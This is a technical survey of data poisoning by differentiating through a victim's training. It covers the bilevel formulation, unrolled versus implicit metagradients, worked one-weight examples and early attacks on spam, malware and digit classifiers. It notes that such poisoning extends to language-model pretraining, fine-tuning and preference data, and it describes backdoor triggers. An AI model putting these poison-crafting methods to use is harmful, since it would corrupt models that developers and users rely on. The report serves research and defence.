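# Data poisoning crafted by differentiating through the victim's training

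## The poisoning problem and the gradient of a training run

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. The attacker adds or alters training examples but does not directly change the model's code or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The attack takes effect when another party trains the model on this data as usual. Researchers call both that party and the resulting model the victim.

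Many poisoning attacks follow a rule of thumb, such as flipping some of the labels. A smaller family calculates the poisons using the gradient of the training run. Training is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, nearly all of them differentiable, so an attacker can differentiate the finished model's behavior with respect to every pixel in every training image. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel. Researchers used this idea against simple classifiers from 2012 on, extended it to neural networks, and by 2026 had applied it to the text that language models train on. The same gradient is useful outside of attacks because it estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior, so the attacks' success is evidence of how accurate such estimates can be.

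### Who alters the data, and to what end

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) surveys the ways an attacker can poison training data. An outsider can put corrupted files on the web and wait for a scraper to collect them, or send bad samples straight to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. In federated learning, where many people's devices train a shared model without pooling their data, a participant controls everything their own device contributes. One of the older attacks in the survey targets SpamBayes, a spam filter built on a simple probabilistic classifier. The attacker fills spam messages with words from ordinary mail. When these messages are labeled "spam" and enter the training set, the filter starts to give ordinary mail a high spam score too.

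*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online malware detector that lets users confirm or dispute its verdict on a file, so a malicious user can submit false corrections. Language models can be poisoned at more points because developers train them in stages. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists pretraining, fine-tuning and preference alignment (training on judgments of which answer is better) as separate points of attack.

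In all these cases the attacker can control or alter only part of the training set, and that share is called the poison budget. A 1% budget on 50,000 training images is 500 images. A result means little without this number, because an attacker who controls half of a training set can ruin the model without any mathematics. Many attacks also limit how far each poisoned example may differ from its original, for instance by capping the change to any one pixel.

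Attackers also differ in what they know. Muñoz-González and colleagues separate perfect knowledge, where the attacker has the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained weights, from limited knowledge, where the attacker lacks some of these. An attacker who lacks the victim's data collects similar data, and one who lacks the algorithm trains a substitute, or surrogate, model and crafts the poisons against that. Perfect knowledge is often unrealistic, but Muñoz-González and colleagues defend it as a worst case that gives an upper bound on the damage.

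In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to make errors on chosen inputs and behave normally on all others. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system transcribes a specific person saying a specific digit. An indiscriminate attack, also called an untargeted, availability or accuracy-degrading attack, aims to lower accuracy on all test data. Some researchers instead use "targeted" to mean that the attacker forces a specific wrong answer, regardless of which inputs are affected, and Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish the two meanings in a footnote.

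In a clean-label attack, the altered examples look normal and carry correct labels. For example, a photo labeled "dog" still clearly shows a dog, but its pixels have been changed in ways a reviewer would overlook. The term doesn't specify the attacker's goal, so a clean-label attack can be targeted or indiscriminate.

A backdoor attack ties the model's misbehavior to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or an unusual phrase, and the model works normally until an input contains it. The attacker must therefore be able to alter both the training data and an input to the deployed model. Goldblum and colleagues mainly divide attacks by whether they require altering an input after deployment. In what they call training-only attacks, the attacker does nothing after deployment, and the model fails on an unmodified input.

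### The bilevel problem

Write $z$ for everything the attacker controls, say the pixel values of all the poisoned images, and $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of values that the attacker's limits allow. The victim minimizes a training loss $L(\theta, z)$ over the weights $\theta$, on clean and poisoned data together; a loss is a number that falls as the model's outputs come closer to the labels. The attacker has a loss of their own, $\phi(\theta)$, which is low when the trained model does what they want. Their problem is

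$$\min_{z \in \mathcal{C}} \; \phi(\theta^*(z)) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^*(z) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta, z).$$

The attacker chooses the poisons so that training on them produces weights with a low value of $\phi$, the attacker's objective. This is a bilevel problem, because the objective of one optimization depends on the solution of another. For a targeted attack, $\phi$ is the model's loss on the chosen input paired with the wrong label that the attacker wants. For an indiscriminate attack, $\phi$ is the negative of the loss on clean held-out data, so minimizing $\phi$ maximizes that loss.

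The poisons affect $\phi$ only through the weights. This makes the problem hard, because the attacker has to train a model on a set of poisons to find out how good it is. Suppose the attacker controls 500 color images of 32 by 32 pixels, or about 1.5 million numbers. Estimating a single gradient by nudging each number separately would take about 1.5 million training runs. Automatic differentiation, which already supplies the gradients for ordinary training, computes all 1.5 million entries in a small multiple of the time of one run, provided that the computer can store the intermediate results. Goldblum and colleagues regard the bilevel problem as the general form of data poisoning and treat most other methods as heuristics for it.

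### Differentiating through the training steps

Real training does not solve the inner problem exactly. It runs for some number of steps $T$ and stops. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, write any such procedure as a loop,

$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z), \qquad t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1,$$

where $s_t$ is the state of training at step $t$ (the weights, plus whatever else the optimizer keeps) and $h_t$ is the update that produces the next state. The attacker's result is $f(z) = \phi(s_T)$, and its gradient with respect to $z$ is the metagradient. Older papers call it the hypergradient or back-gradient. Take the derivative of one update:

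$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{dz} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{ds_t}{dz} + \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}.$$

The new state changes for two reasons. The old state had already changed, and the update passes that change on; and the poisons enter the update directly. The starting state $s_0$ does not depend on $z$, so $ds_0/dz = 0$, and substituting each step into the next gives

$$\nabla_z f = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \; \underbrace{\nabla\phi(s_T)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial h_{T-1}}{\partial s_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial s_{t+1}}}_{A_{t+1}} \;\cdot\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}.$$

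The gradient has one term for each training step. The factor $\partial h_t/\partial z$ is the direct effect of the poisons at that step, and $A_{t+1}$ carries that effect through the remaining steps to the attacker's loss. Writing training out as one long computation and applying the chain rule through it is called unrolling.

For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the direct effect is $-\eta$ times a mixed second derivative, which measures how much the training gradient changes when a pixel changes. The carrying factor for one step is $I - \eta H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. With a modest learning rate, this factor is below one along directions in which the loss curves upward, so later steps remove part of an early change. Along flat directions it is exactly one, so the change lasts to the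 end of training.

Where the loss curves downward, the factor exceeds one, and a product of thousands of such factors can become extremely large. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a language model of 86 million parameters trained for 30,518 steps. The quantity that the backward calculation carries grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, until 44.7% of the final scores overflowed the computer's number format.

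The update $h_t$ also has to be the one the victim uses. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that earlier formulas of this kind assume plain stochastic gradient descent, while developers train nearly all modern models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, estimated the effects of leaving an example out of one step, and compared the estimates with the effects they measured by retraining. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.12 with the formula for plain gradient descent and 0.51 with the formula for AdamW.

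The order of the calculation affects how much computation and storage it needs. The recursion can run forward alongside training and store almost nothing, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) does for the weight of a single training example. But the forward version carries a separate vector, as long as the model's whole list of weights, for every number in $z$, which is impractical with 1.5 million pixels. The backward version starts from $A_T = \nabla\phi(s_T)$ and computes $A_t = A_{t+1} \cdot \partial h_t/\partial s_t$ for decreasing $t$, so it carries one vector however many poisons there are. But it needs the training states in reverse order, and storing them takes a lot of space. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that a naive implementation would fill terabytes even for a toy model of handwritten digits. Muñoz-González and colleagues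 avoided this by running the training steps in reverse, and Engstrom and colleagues by replaying stretches of training from saved states.

### What implicit differentiation assumes

Implicit differentiation ignores the steps and starts from a fact about the end point. If training has converged to a minimum, the training gradient there is zero. When the attacker changes $z$ a little, the minimum moves, and at its new place the gradient is again zero. Differentiating the condition $\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*(z), z) = 0$ with respect to $z$ gives

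$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dz} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial z\,\partial\theta} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{dz} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial z\,\partial\theta}.$$

Implicit differentiation is appealing because it uses only the final weights. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that it needs one saved copy of the model, while unrolling needs one for each of the $T$ steps. However, the classical derivation assumes that a unique minimum exists and that training has reached it, and the formula requires an invertible Hessian. Neural networks seldom meet these conditions, and in practice people use the weights from wherever training happened to stop.

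Where the assumptions hold, the two methods agree. If the Hessian stays fixed at $H$, unrolling adds up $\eta\,[I + (I-\eta H) + (I-\eta H)^2 + \cdots]$ and multiplies the sum by the same mixed derivative with the same minus sign. This geometric series converges to $H^{-1}$ if the learning rate is small enough and $H$ is positive definite. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a much more general version. Under a suitably decaying learning rate, and if training settles into a local minimum, the unrolled derivative for an example's weight converges to the implicit one plus a component along the flat directions of the loss, which depends on the history of the run. On a small regression task, the predictions of the two methods reached a correlation of about 90% late in training but agreed much less early on.

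### Two steps by hand

A model with a single weight $w$ shows all of this in numbers. The model's prediction is $w$ itself. The training set has two examples: a clean one with label 1, and a poisoned one whose label $p$ the attacker chooses. The victim starts at $w_0 = 0$ and takes two gradient steps at learning rate 0.25 on the training loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-p)^2.$$

The attacker wants to raise the validation loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$.

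The training gradient is $2w - 1 - p$, so each step is $w_{t+1} = 0.5\,w_t + 0.25(1+p)$. The 0.5 is the carrying factor, one minus the learning rate times a curvature of 2. The 0.25 in front of $p$ is the direct effect. Then

$$w_1 = 0.25(1+p), \qquad w_2 = 0.125(1+p) + 0.25(1+p) = 0.375(1+p).$$

The derivative of $w_2$ with respect to $p$ is 0.375, the sum of a contribution from each step. Step one contributes 0.25, which step two halves to 0.125, and step two adds another 0.25. If the victim kept training, the sum 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … would approach 0.5. The implicit formula gives this limit directly as −(−1)/2, because the mixed derivative is −1 and the curvature is 2. This agrees with the minimum of the training loss, $(1+p)/2$, which moves by 0.5 per unit of $p$.

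Suppose now that the poisoned label starts out honest, at $p = 1$, and that the attacker considers moving it to 0.

| | $p = 1$ | $p = 0$ |
|--|--|--|
| Weight after step one | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Weight after step two | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Validation loss after step two | 0.031 | 0.195 |
| Weight at convergence | 1 | 0.5 |
| Validation loss at convergence | 0 | 0.125 |

At $p = 1$ the validation loss after two steps has slope $w_2 - 1 = -0.25$ in the weight. Multiplying by 0.375 gives a metagradient of −0.094, so the attacker can raise the loss by lowering $p$. The implicit calculation gives 0 because it uses the converged weight, $w = 1$, where the validation loss is flat. That is correct for a victim who trains to convergence, but an attacker can't use it against a victim who stops after two steps. Inserting the weight 0.75 into the implicit formula, as people do with real networks, gives −0.125,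 which has the right sign but is a third too large in magnitude.

The metagradient is only a slope, so it predicts small changes in $p$ better than large ones. Moving $p$ from 1 to 0 raises the loss by 0.164, while the slope predicts a rise of 0.094, because the loss curve steepens as $p$ falls. For a move of 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.0094 and the observed rise is 0.0101. As with any gradient method, attackers therefore take a small step and compute the gradient again, in this case after retraining. How far they can move before the slope becomes a poor guide depends on the training procedure, and Engstrom and colleagues call their measure of this metasmoothness.

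### The same derivative as attribution

Training-data attribution aims to determine how a model's behavior would change if someone removed, added or altered particular training examples. Retraining on the changed data would give the answer, but it takes too much compute to repeat for each example in a large dataset. Attribution methods instead estimate the answer with the derivative above, using a different choice of $z$. Each training example has a weight that multiplies its loss, 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent, and $z$ is the list of these weights. The metagradient then has one entry per example, which estimates how a slight change in that example's weight would affect some output of the model.

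The predicted effect of deleting a group of training examples is the sum of their metagradient entries with the sign reversed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that a single metagradient therefore gives a prediction for every possible subset of the training data. The prediction has the same weakness as in the toy example, because deleting an example moves its weight all the way from 1 to 0. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed exact metagradients for data weights and found that their predictions were almost perfect when they dropped a random 1% of the training data, but worse when they dropped 20%.

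Ilyas and Engstrom call the exact derivative with respect to data weights "the influence function". Most of the literature reserves that name for the implicit method, which uses the inverse Hessian at the final weights, and the rest of this report does the same. An influence function in this sense is an attribution method that does not account for the training run, unlike trajectory-aware attribution, which follows the run step by step.

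The distinction matters because the same example can have quite different effects in two runs on identical data, as even the one-weight model shows.

The effect of a poisoned example depends on when the victim trains on it. Suppose the victim trains for two steps, using one example per step, with the update $w_{t+1} = 0.75\,w_t + 0.25 \times \text{label}$. The derivative of the final weight with respect to the poisoned label $p$ is 0.1875 if the poisoned example comes first and 0.25 if it comes second. Influence functions miss this difference because they depend only on the final model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) criticizes them for giving identical data points the same value regardless of their position in the training sequence. Bae and colleagues describe the case that matters most for language models, in which a developer trains on one dataset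 and then on another. The final weights may no longer be optimal for the first dataset, because the model has forgotten part of it, and the implicit formula cannot separate the two stages.

Initialization can change the sign of a poison's effect as well as its size. Suppose the same model starts at $w_0 = 2$ instead of 0, with both examples again used at every step and $p = 1$ as before. After two steps the weight is 1.25, above the right answer, and the metagradient is +0.094. Moving the poisoned label to 0, which harmed the run that started at 0, now lowers the validation loss from 0.031 to 0.008.

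The stopping time determines how much of the long-run effect of $p$ reaches the weight. The derivative of the weight with respect to $p$ is 0.25 after one step, 0.375 after two, 0.4375 after three, and 0.5 only in the limit. The stopping time also determines whether an example matters. If the second example has its unpoisoned label of 1, deleting it does not change a converged model, since both examples pull toward the same weight. After two steps, however, the deletion raises the validation loss from 0.031 to 0.158, because the second example was speeding up training.

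Real networks show the same dependence on the run. Lee and colleagues scored blocks of training text by their effect on a model's arithmetic, then scored the same blocks again with a different random seed, batch size or optimizer. The rankings were nearly unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Within a single run, however, scores over short stretches of training predicted the results of retraining well, so they measured real effects in that run.

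Researchers have dealt with the randomness of training in two ways. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initialization and the data order and ask how one specific model would have turned out if its training data had been different, which makes the answer fully predictable in principle. Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep the randomness and ask how a change in the data shifts the whole distribution of models that training might produce. They find examples whose removal barely changes the average output but makes the output vary much more from run to run.

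An attacker cannot choose the random seed or the order of the training examples. The victim usually draws both after the poisons are in place, so a poison has to work on runs that the attacker never sees, and a metagradient that is exact for the attacker's own run may be wrong for the victim's. The earliest attacks did not face this problem because their victims were classifiers with convex training losses, for which the end point of training does not depend on the starting point.

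## From support vector machines to back-gradient poisoning, 2012–2017

The early gradient-based attacks used implicit differentiation, taking derivatives of the equations that hold at the end of training. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) did this for a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin.

### One added point against a support vector machine

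A support vector machine gives an input $x$ the score

$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, y_j\, K(x_j, x) + b$$

and predicts a class from its sign. The sum runs over the training points $x_j$ with labels $y_j = \pm 1$, and $K$ is a measure of similarity, such as the dot product. Training sets the offset $b$ and the coefficients $\alpha_j$, which must lie between 0 and a cap $C$. The training loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, which is zero for a point that scores at least 1 on its own side. After training, a point with $\alpha_j = 0$ lies safely on its own side and has no effect on the boundary. A point with $\alpha_j$ strictly between 0 and $C$ sits exactly on the edge of the margin, where $y_j f(x_j) = 1$. Points at the cap lie inside the margin or on the wrong side.

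The attacker adds one point $x_c$ with a fixed label and moves it around to raise the hinge loss on a validation set. As $x_c$ moves, its similarity to the other points changes, and the victim's training responds with new coefficients. Biggio and colleagues predicted the response from the conditions that hold at the optimum: the points on the edge of the margin must keep a score of exactly 1, and the sum of $\alpha_j y_j$ must stay at zero. Differentiating these equalities with respect to one coordinate $u$ of the poison gives

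$$\sum_{j \in s} Q_{ij}\,\alpha_j' + y_i\, b' = -\,Q_{ic}'\,\alpha_c \quad \text{for each } i \in s, \qquad \sum_{j \in s} y_j\,\alpha_j' = 0 .$$

Here a prime marks a derivative with respect to $u$, $s$ is the list of points on the edge of the margin, and $Q_{ij}$ is the similarity of points $i$ and $j$ multiplied by their two labels. The equations are linear in the unknowns $b'$ and $\alpha_j'$. Solving them means multiplying the direct effect of the poison by an inverse matrix, as in the implicit derivative of the previous section. The matrix has one row for each point on the edge, plus one more, so inverting it takes little computation when the training set is small.

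The factor $\alpha_c$ in the first equation falls to zero if the poison point moves to where its label is clearly correct. The gradient then vanishes and the attack stalls, so Biggio and colleagues start from a copy of a real point of the class under attack and flip its label.

The prediction also fails as soon as some training point moves onto or off the edge of the margin, because the list $s$ then changes. Finding the largest step that leaves $s$ unchanged is hard, so the attack takes small steps of fixed size. After each step, it updates the trained solution with an incremental algorithm, which takes less computation than retraining.

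Biggio and colleagues first tested the method on two-dimensional toy data. They trained a classifier for each possible position of the poison in a box, mapped the validation error, and saw that the gradient led to a good local maximum. They then trained classifiers on 100 images from MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. In individual example runs, a single poison raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than flipping its label did before the gradient steps began. In repeated runs with more poisons, the error grew steadily with their share of the training data but varied a lot from run to run, which they attributed to the small datasets.

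The attack changed its poisons in obvious ways. A 7 with the label "1" gradually lost its bent lower stroke and came to look more like a 1. Biggio and colleagues list two further obstacles to using the attack in practice. The attacker has to control the poison's label, but a spam filter's users label its messages, and a sender cannot make them choose the label the attack needs. The attack also produces only a list of feature values, so for email or software the attacker still has to find a real message or program with those features.

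### The inverse Hessian

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the approach to any learner with a convex, regular training objective, provided that the attacker changes continuous quantities. They replace the victim's training with its stationarity conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which extend "the gradient is zero" to problems with constraints) and differentiate those. For a victim without constraints, combining the implicit derivative from the previous section with the gradient of the attacker's loss $\phi$ gives

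$$\nabla_z\, \phi(\theta^*(z)) = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial z\,\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \phi(\theta^*).$$

The formula, read from right to left, starts with the direction in weight space that most increases the attacker's loss. The inverse Hessian rescales this direction, giving more weight to components along which the loss on the rest of the training data rises slowly. The mixed derivative then converts the result into changes to the poison.

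Logistic regression shows what the mixed derivative contains. For one training example $(x, y)$ with $y = \pm 1$, let $\sigma$ be the probability that the model gives to the example's label. The mixed derivative is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x\,\partial w} = \sigma(1-\sigma)\, x\, w^{\top} - (1-\sigma)\, y\, I .$$

The first term arises because changing $x$ changes how well the model fits the example, and thus how strongly the example pulls on the weights. The second arises because changing $x$ also changes the direction of the pull. Both terms contain $1-\sigma$, so the attacker gains almost nothing by changing an example that the model already fits with near certainty. A flipped label is therefore a good starting point.

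Mei and Zhu measured their attacks differently from Biggio and colleagues. They let the attacker alter the whole training set and measured the total size of the changes, not the share of examples poisoned. On Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails described by 57 word and character frequencies, they aimed to make a logistic-regression spam filter ignore the word "credit". The obvious method, setting the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email, requires a total change of 390 on their scale. The gradient method reached the same weights with a total change of 232, by lowering the word's frequency in spam and raising it in legitimate mail.

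In another experiment they hid a warming trend in the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin stayed frozen each winter from 1900 to 2000. The best attack changed every year's figure slightly when they penalized the sum of squared changes, but changed only the last year's figure, by a large amount, when they penalized the sum of absolute changes. The form of an optimal poison therefore depends heavily on how the researcher limits the attacker.

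Inverting the Hessian takes a lot of time and memory for larger models. With $p$ weights, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. Logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits has about 7,850 weights, so its Hessian has 62 million entries and fits in memory. A small convolutional network with 450,000 weights has a Hessian of about 200 billion entries, or 800 gigabytes at four bytes each.

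An attacker can avoid most of this cost. The formula needs only the vector $v = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\phi$, which solves the linear system $Hv = \nabla_\theta\phi$. The conjugate gradient method solves such a system step by step, using only products of $H$ with a vector, and a program can get each product from two ordinary gradients:

$$H v \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta + h v) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{h} \quad \text{for small } h.$$

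The requirement that training converge exactly is harder to avoid. Muñoz-González and colleagues pointed out that training problems are always solved to finite accuracy, and that a loose stopping rule can make the gradient too imprecise to use. The attacker also has to retrain to high accuracy each time they change the poison. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that the approach would not work in practice for deep networks.

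### Invisible changes to training images

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the implicit formula to images that had passed through a deep network. Their main subject was attribution, and they derived the poisoning gradient as the influence of a small change to a training input on the loss at one test point. They note that it is equivalent to the gradients of Biggio and colleagues and of Mei and Zhu. The vector $v$ depends on the test point and not on the training example, so an attacker can compute it once and reuse it for every training image.

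Koh and Liang attacked Inception v3, an image-recognition network already trained on other data. They kept every layer fixed except the top one, which they trained on 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. The network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they ran a separate targeted attack, changing the pixels of a few training images over 100 rounds and retraining after each round. They did not change the labels.

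| Training images altered | Share of the training set | Test images misclassified afterward |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 0.06% | 335 of 591 (57%) |
| 2 | 0.11% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 590 of 591 |

Koh and Liang required the changes to be so small that rounding every pixel to the usual 256 levels of an 8-bit image would restore the original picture. Saving the poisoned images as ordinary 8-bit files would therefore erase the poison. The experiment shows how sensitive the classifier was to its training data, but an attacker who could only supply such files could not have carried it out.

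The network's fixed layers amplified the changes. In pixel space, the poisons moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the center of its class. In the space of features that the top layer receives, they moved by about the full average distance. Koh and Liang suggest that a defender could look for poisons in this feature space.

In one attack, the most useful training image to alter contained both a dog and a fish. The model's confidence in its label was 77%, the lowest in the training set; the next lowest was 90%. This fits the factor $1-\sigma$ in the logistic-regression formula. Altering that image alone made the model misclassify 16 of 30 photographs of the first author's dog.

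Training only the top layer of a network is the same as fitting a logistic regression to fixed features. The training loss is convex, so the implicit formula applies and the attacker can predict the victim's response accurately. The gradient still runs back through all of Inception to reach the pixels, but the lower layers do not change when the victim trains. The experiment therefore did not test whether an attacker can predict how a deep network's features will change during training on poisoned data.

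Koh and Liang tested the formula outside its assumptions, although not in an attack. They trained a convolutional network of 2,616 weights on a tenth of MNIST and stopped before it converged, when the Hessian was not positive definite. After adding a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, they predicted the effect of removing each of the 100 most influential training images. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured effects. However, they measured each effect by continuing to train without the image from the weights where they had stopped, so the test excludes the image's effect on earlier training.

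Koh and Liang also tested the formula on a support vector machine, where it greatly overestimated the effect of removing a point. The second derivative of the hinge loss is zero on both sides of its kink, so it does not depend on how near a point is to the kink. Biggio and colleagues had dealt with the same difficulty by taking tiny steps. Koh and Liang replaced the kink with a smooth curve when computing the influence, and the correlation between the predicted and measured effects rose to 0.95.

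### Back-gradient descent

Muñoz-González and colleagues dropped the assumption that training converges and unrolled a fixed number $T$ of gradient-descent steps. The method came from hyperparameter tuning, the choice of settings such as the learning rate. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) computed the gradient of validation loss with respect to such settings by going backward through training. They also treated the pixels of training images as settings, adjusting ten initially blank images, one for each digit, until a network trained on them did well on real digits. A poisoning attack uses the same kind of gradient to make the network do badly.

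The attack starts from a copy of a training example with a changed label, which then stays fixed. Each round has four parts.

1. Train the model for $T$ steps on the clean data and the current poison, using $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w L(w_t, x_c)$.
2. Go backward through the steps to get the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poison $x_c$.
3. Move the poison a little along this gradient.
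4. If the poison has left the permitted range, move it back to the nearest permitted value.

The attacker stops when a round raises the validation loss by no more than a small threshold. To make several poisons, the attacker optimizes them one at a time, holding the others fixed, and goes through the whole set more than once.

The second part is the new one. The backward pass keeps a vector $A$, as long as the list of weights, and a running total $G$, as long as the poison. $A$ begins as the gradient of the validation loss at the final weights $w_T$, and $G$ begins at zero. Then, for $t = T, T-1, \dots, 1$, the algorithm computes

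$$G \leftarrow G - \eta\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_c\,\partial w}\right)^{\!\top}\! A, \qquad A \leftarrow A - \eta\, H A, \qquad w_{t-1} = w_t + \eta\,\nabla_w L(w_t, x_c).$$

The first two updates compute the unrolled formula of the previous section from the last step to the first. One adds a step's direct effect to the total, and the other carries $A$ back across the step. Each multiplies a matrix of second derivatives by a vector, and two gradients are enough to approximate the product without computing the full matrix. A backward step therefore takes a few gradient evaluations, and the whole pass takes time proportional to $T$, as training does. The final total $G$ is the metagradient.

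Both second derivatives depend on the weights at each step. The third update rebuilds those weights by undoing the training steps one at a time, so the attacker does not have to store them.

### Is the reversal exact?

Muñoz-González and colleagues write that gradient descent with a fixed step size can be traced backward exactly, but their algorithm does so only approximately. Training went from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$ by subtracting $\eta$ times the gradient at $w_{t-1}$, so undoing the step means adding the same amount back. The backward pass does not yet have $w_{t-1}$, so it uses the gradient at $w_t$ instead. For a small learning rate, the two gradients differ by roughly $\eta H \nabla L$, which leaves an error of about $\eta^2 H \nabla L$ in the rebuilt weights at every step.

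The one-weight model from the previous section shows the size of the error. With an honest label, its weight went from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75. The training gradient at 0.75 is −0.5, so reversing the step from there gives 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625 instead of 0.5. The next step back gives 0.4375 instead of 0.

If the loss has curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, a training step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$, and the approximate reversal multiplies it by $1 + \eta\lambda$. After $T$ steps forward and $T$ steps back, a fraction $(1 - \eta^2\lambda^2)^T$ of the original distance remains. When $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01 and $T$ is 100, that fraction is 99%, and the error hardly matters. When $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, it is 37%, so the rebuilt starting point is much closer to the minimum than the true one.

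The backward pass can return a correct metagradient even when its weights are wrong. In the one-weight model, it returns the correct −0.094 because both second derivatives are constants. When the poison is an image, the mixed derivative depends on the weights, as the logistic-regression formula shows, so errors in the weights carry over into the metagradient. The algorithm also evaluates each step's second derivatives at the weights where the step ended, although the chain rule requires the weights where it began.

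A more careful attacker could find $w_{t-1}$ by solving the equation $w_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_w L(w_{t-1}) = w_t$ numerically. On a convex loss it has a single solution as long as $\eta$ is below one over the largest curvature, but rounding error grows as the attacker steps backward. Each training step multiplies the difference between two weight vectors by $1 - \eta\lambda$ along a direction of curvature $\lambda$, so reversing the step divides it by the same factor. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.5, errors double at each step back, and after 60 steps an initial error of $10^{-16}$ has grown to about 100.

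Maclaurin and colleagues had met this obstacle two years earlier in a setting where the training steps can be reversed directly. They used gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a velocity, a decaying average of past gradients, alongside the weights. To go back one step, they subtracted the velocity from the weights, computed the gradient at the recovered point, and used it to recover the earlier velocity. Recovering the velocity requires dividing by the decay factor, usually around 0.9. In plain gradient descent this factor is zero, so their method does not apply.

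They report that even with momentum, naive reversal "fails utterly due to finite numerical precision", because repeated division by the decay factor makes rounding errors grow exponentially. They trace the problem to optimization, which ideally takes every starting point to the same optimum and so destroys the information about where it began. They fix this by storing the few bits that each multiplication loses, which with a decay factor of 0.9 takes about 1/200 of the memory needed to store the whole run. Muñoz-González and colleagues' algorithm does not store these bits.

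An attacker can also save the weights during training. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) described a backward method that does not need reversible training. Memory was not a real constraint for most of the poisoning experiments of 2017. The small neural network that Muñoz-González and colleagues trained on spam has about 570 weights, and 200 saved copies take up less than a megabyte. Reversal becomes worthwhile with much larger models and longer runs, though its errors also have more steps to accumulate in longer runs.

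### Spam, malware and digits

Muñoz-González and colleagues first tried the attack on spam and malware detection. The spam data, from Spambase, had 54 features, each recording whether a given word occurs in an email. The malware data described 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless programs by 400 yes-or-no features. The victims were a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units, a logistic regression, and Adaline, a linear classifier trained with squared error. They truncated training at 200 steps for the network, 100 for logistic regression and 80 for Adaline, which they found enough for stable gradients. In each of ten random splits, the victim had 100 clean training examples and the attacker added up to 20 poisons. Another 400 examples were used to measure the validation loss.

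An attacker with perfect knowledge and control of 15% of the training data could raise the test error on Spambase to as much as 30% for both linear classifiers and 25% for the neural network. On the ransomware data, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models. Because the poisoning budgets were large and the training sets very small, these results are better evidence that the gradient works on these models than of how much the attack would harm a spam filter trained on thousands of messages.

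The researchers also tested poisons crafted against a surrogate that used a different learning algorithm from the victim's. Poisons made against logistic regression did about as much damage to Adaline, and vice versa. Both sets did less damage to the neural network, though the effect was still noticeable. Poisons made against the neural network did much less damage to the linear models. The researchers believed this was the first demonstration that poisons transfer between learning algorithms.

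The digit experiments used logistic regression on all ten MNIST classes, with 1,000 training images and 60 training steps. In an indiscriminate attack, 60 poisons, just under 6% of the training set, almost doubled the test error. Adding the same number of images with random wrong labels had much less effect. In a second experiment, the attacker wanted 8s classified as 3s and did not care about the other digits. The validation set contained only 8s with the label "3", and the attacker lowered the loss on it instead of raising it. With 40 poisons, under 4% of the training set, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%. Errors on 3s also rose slightly, and the other digits were largely unaffected.

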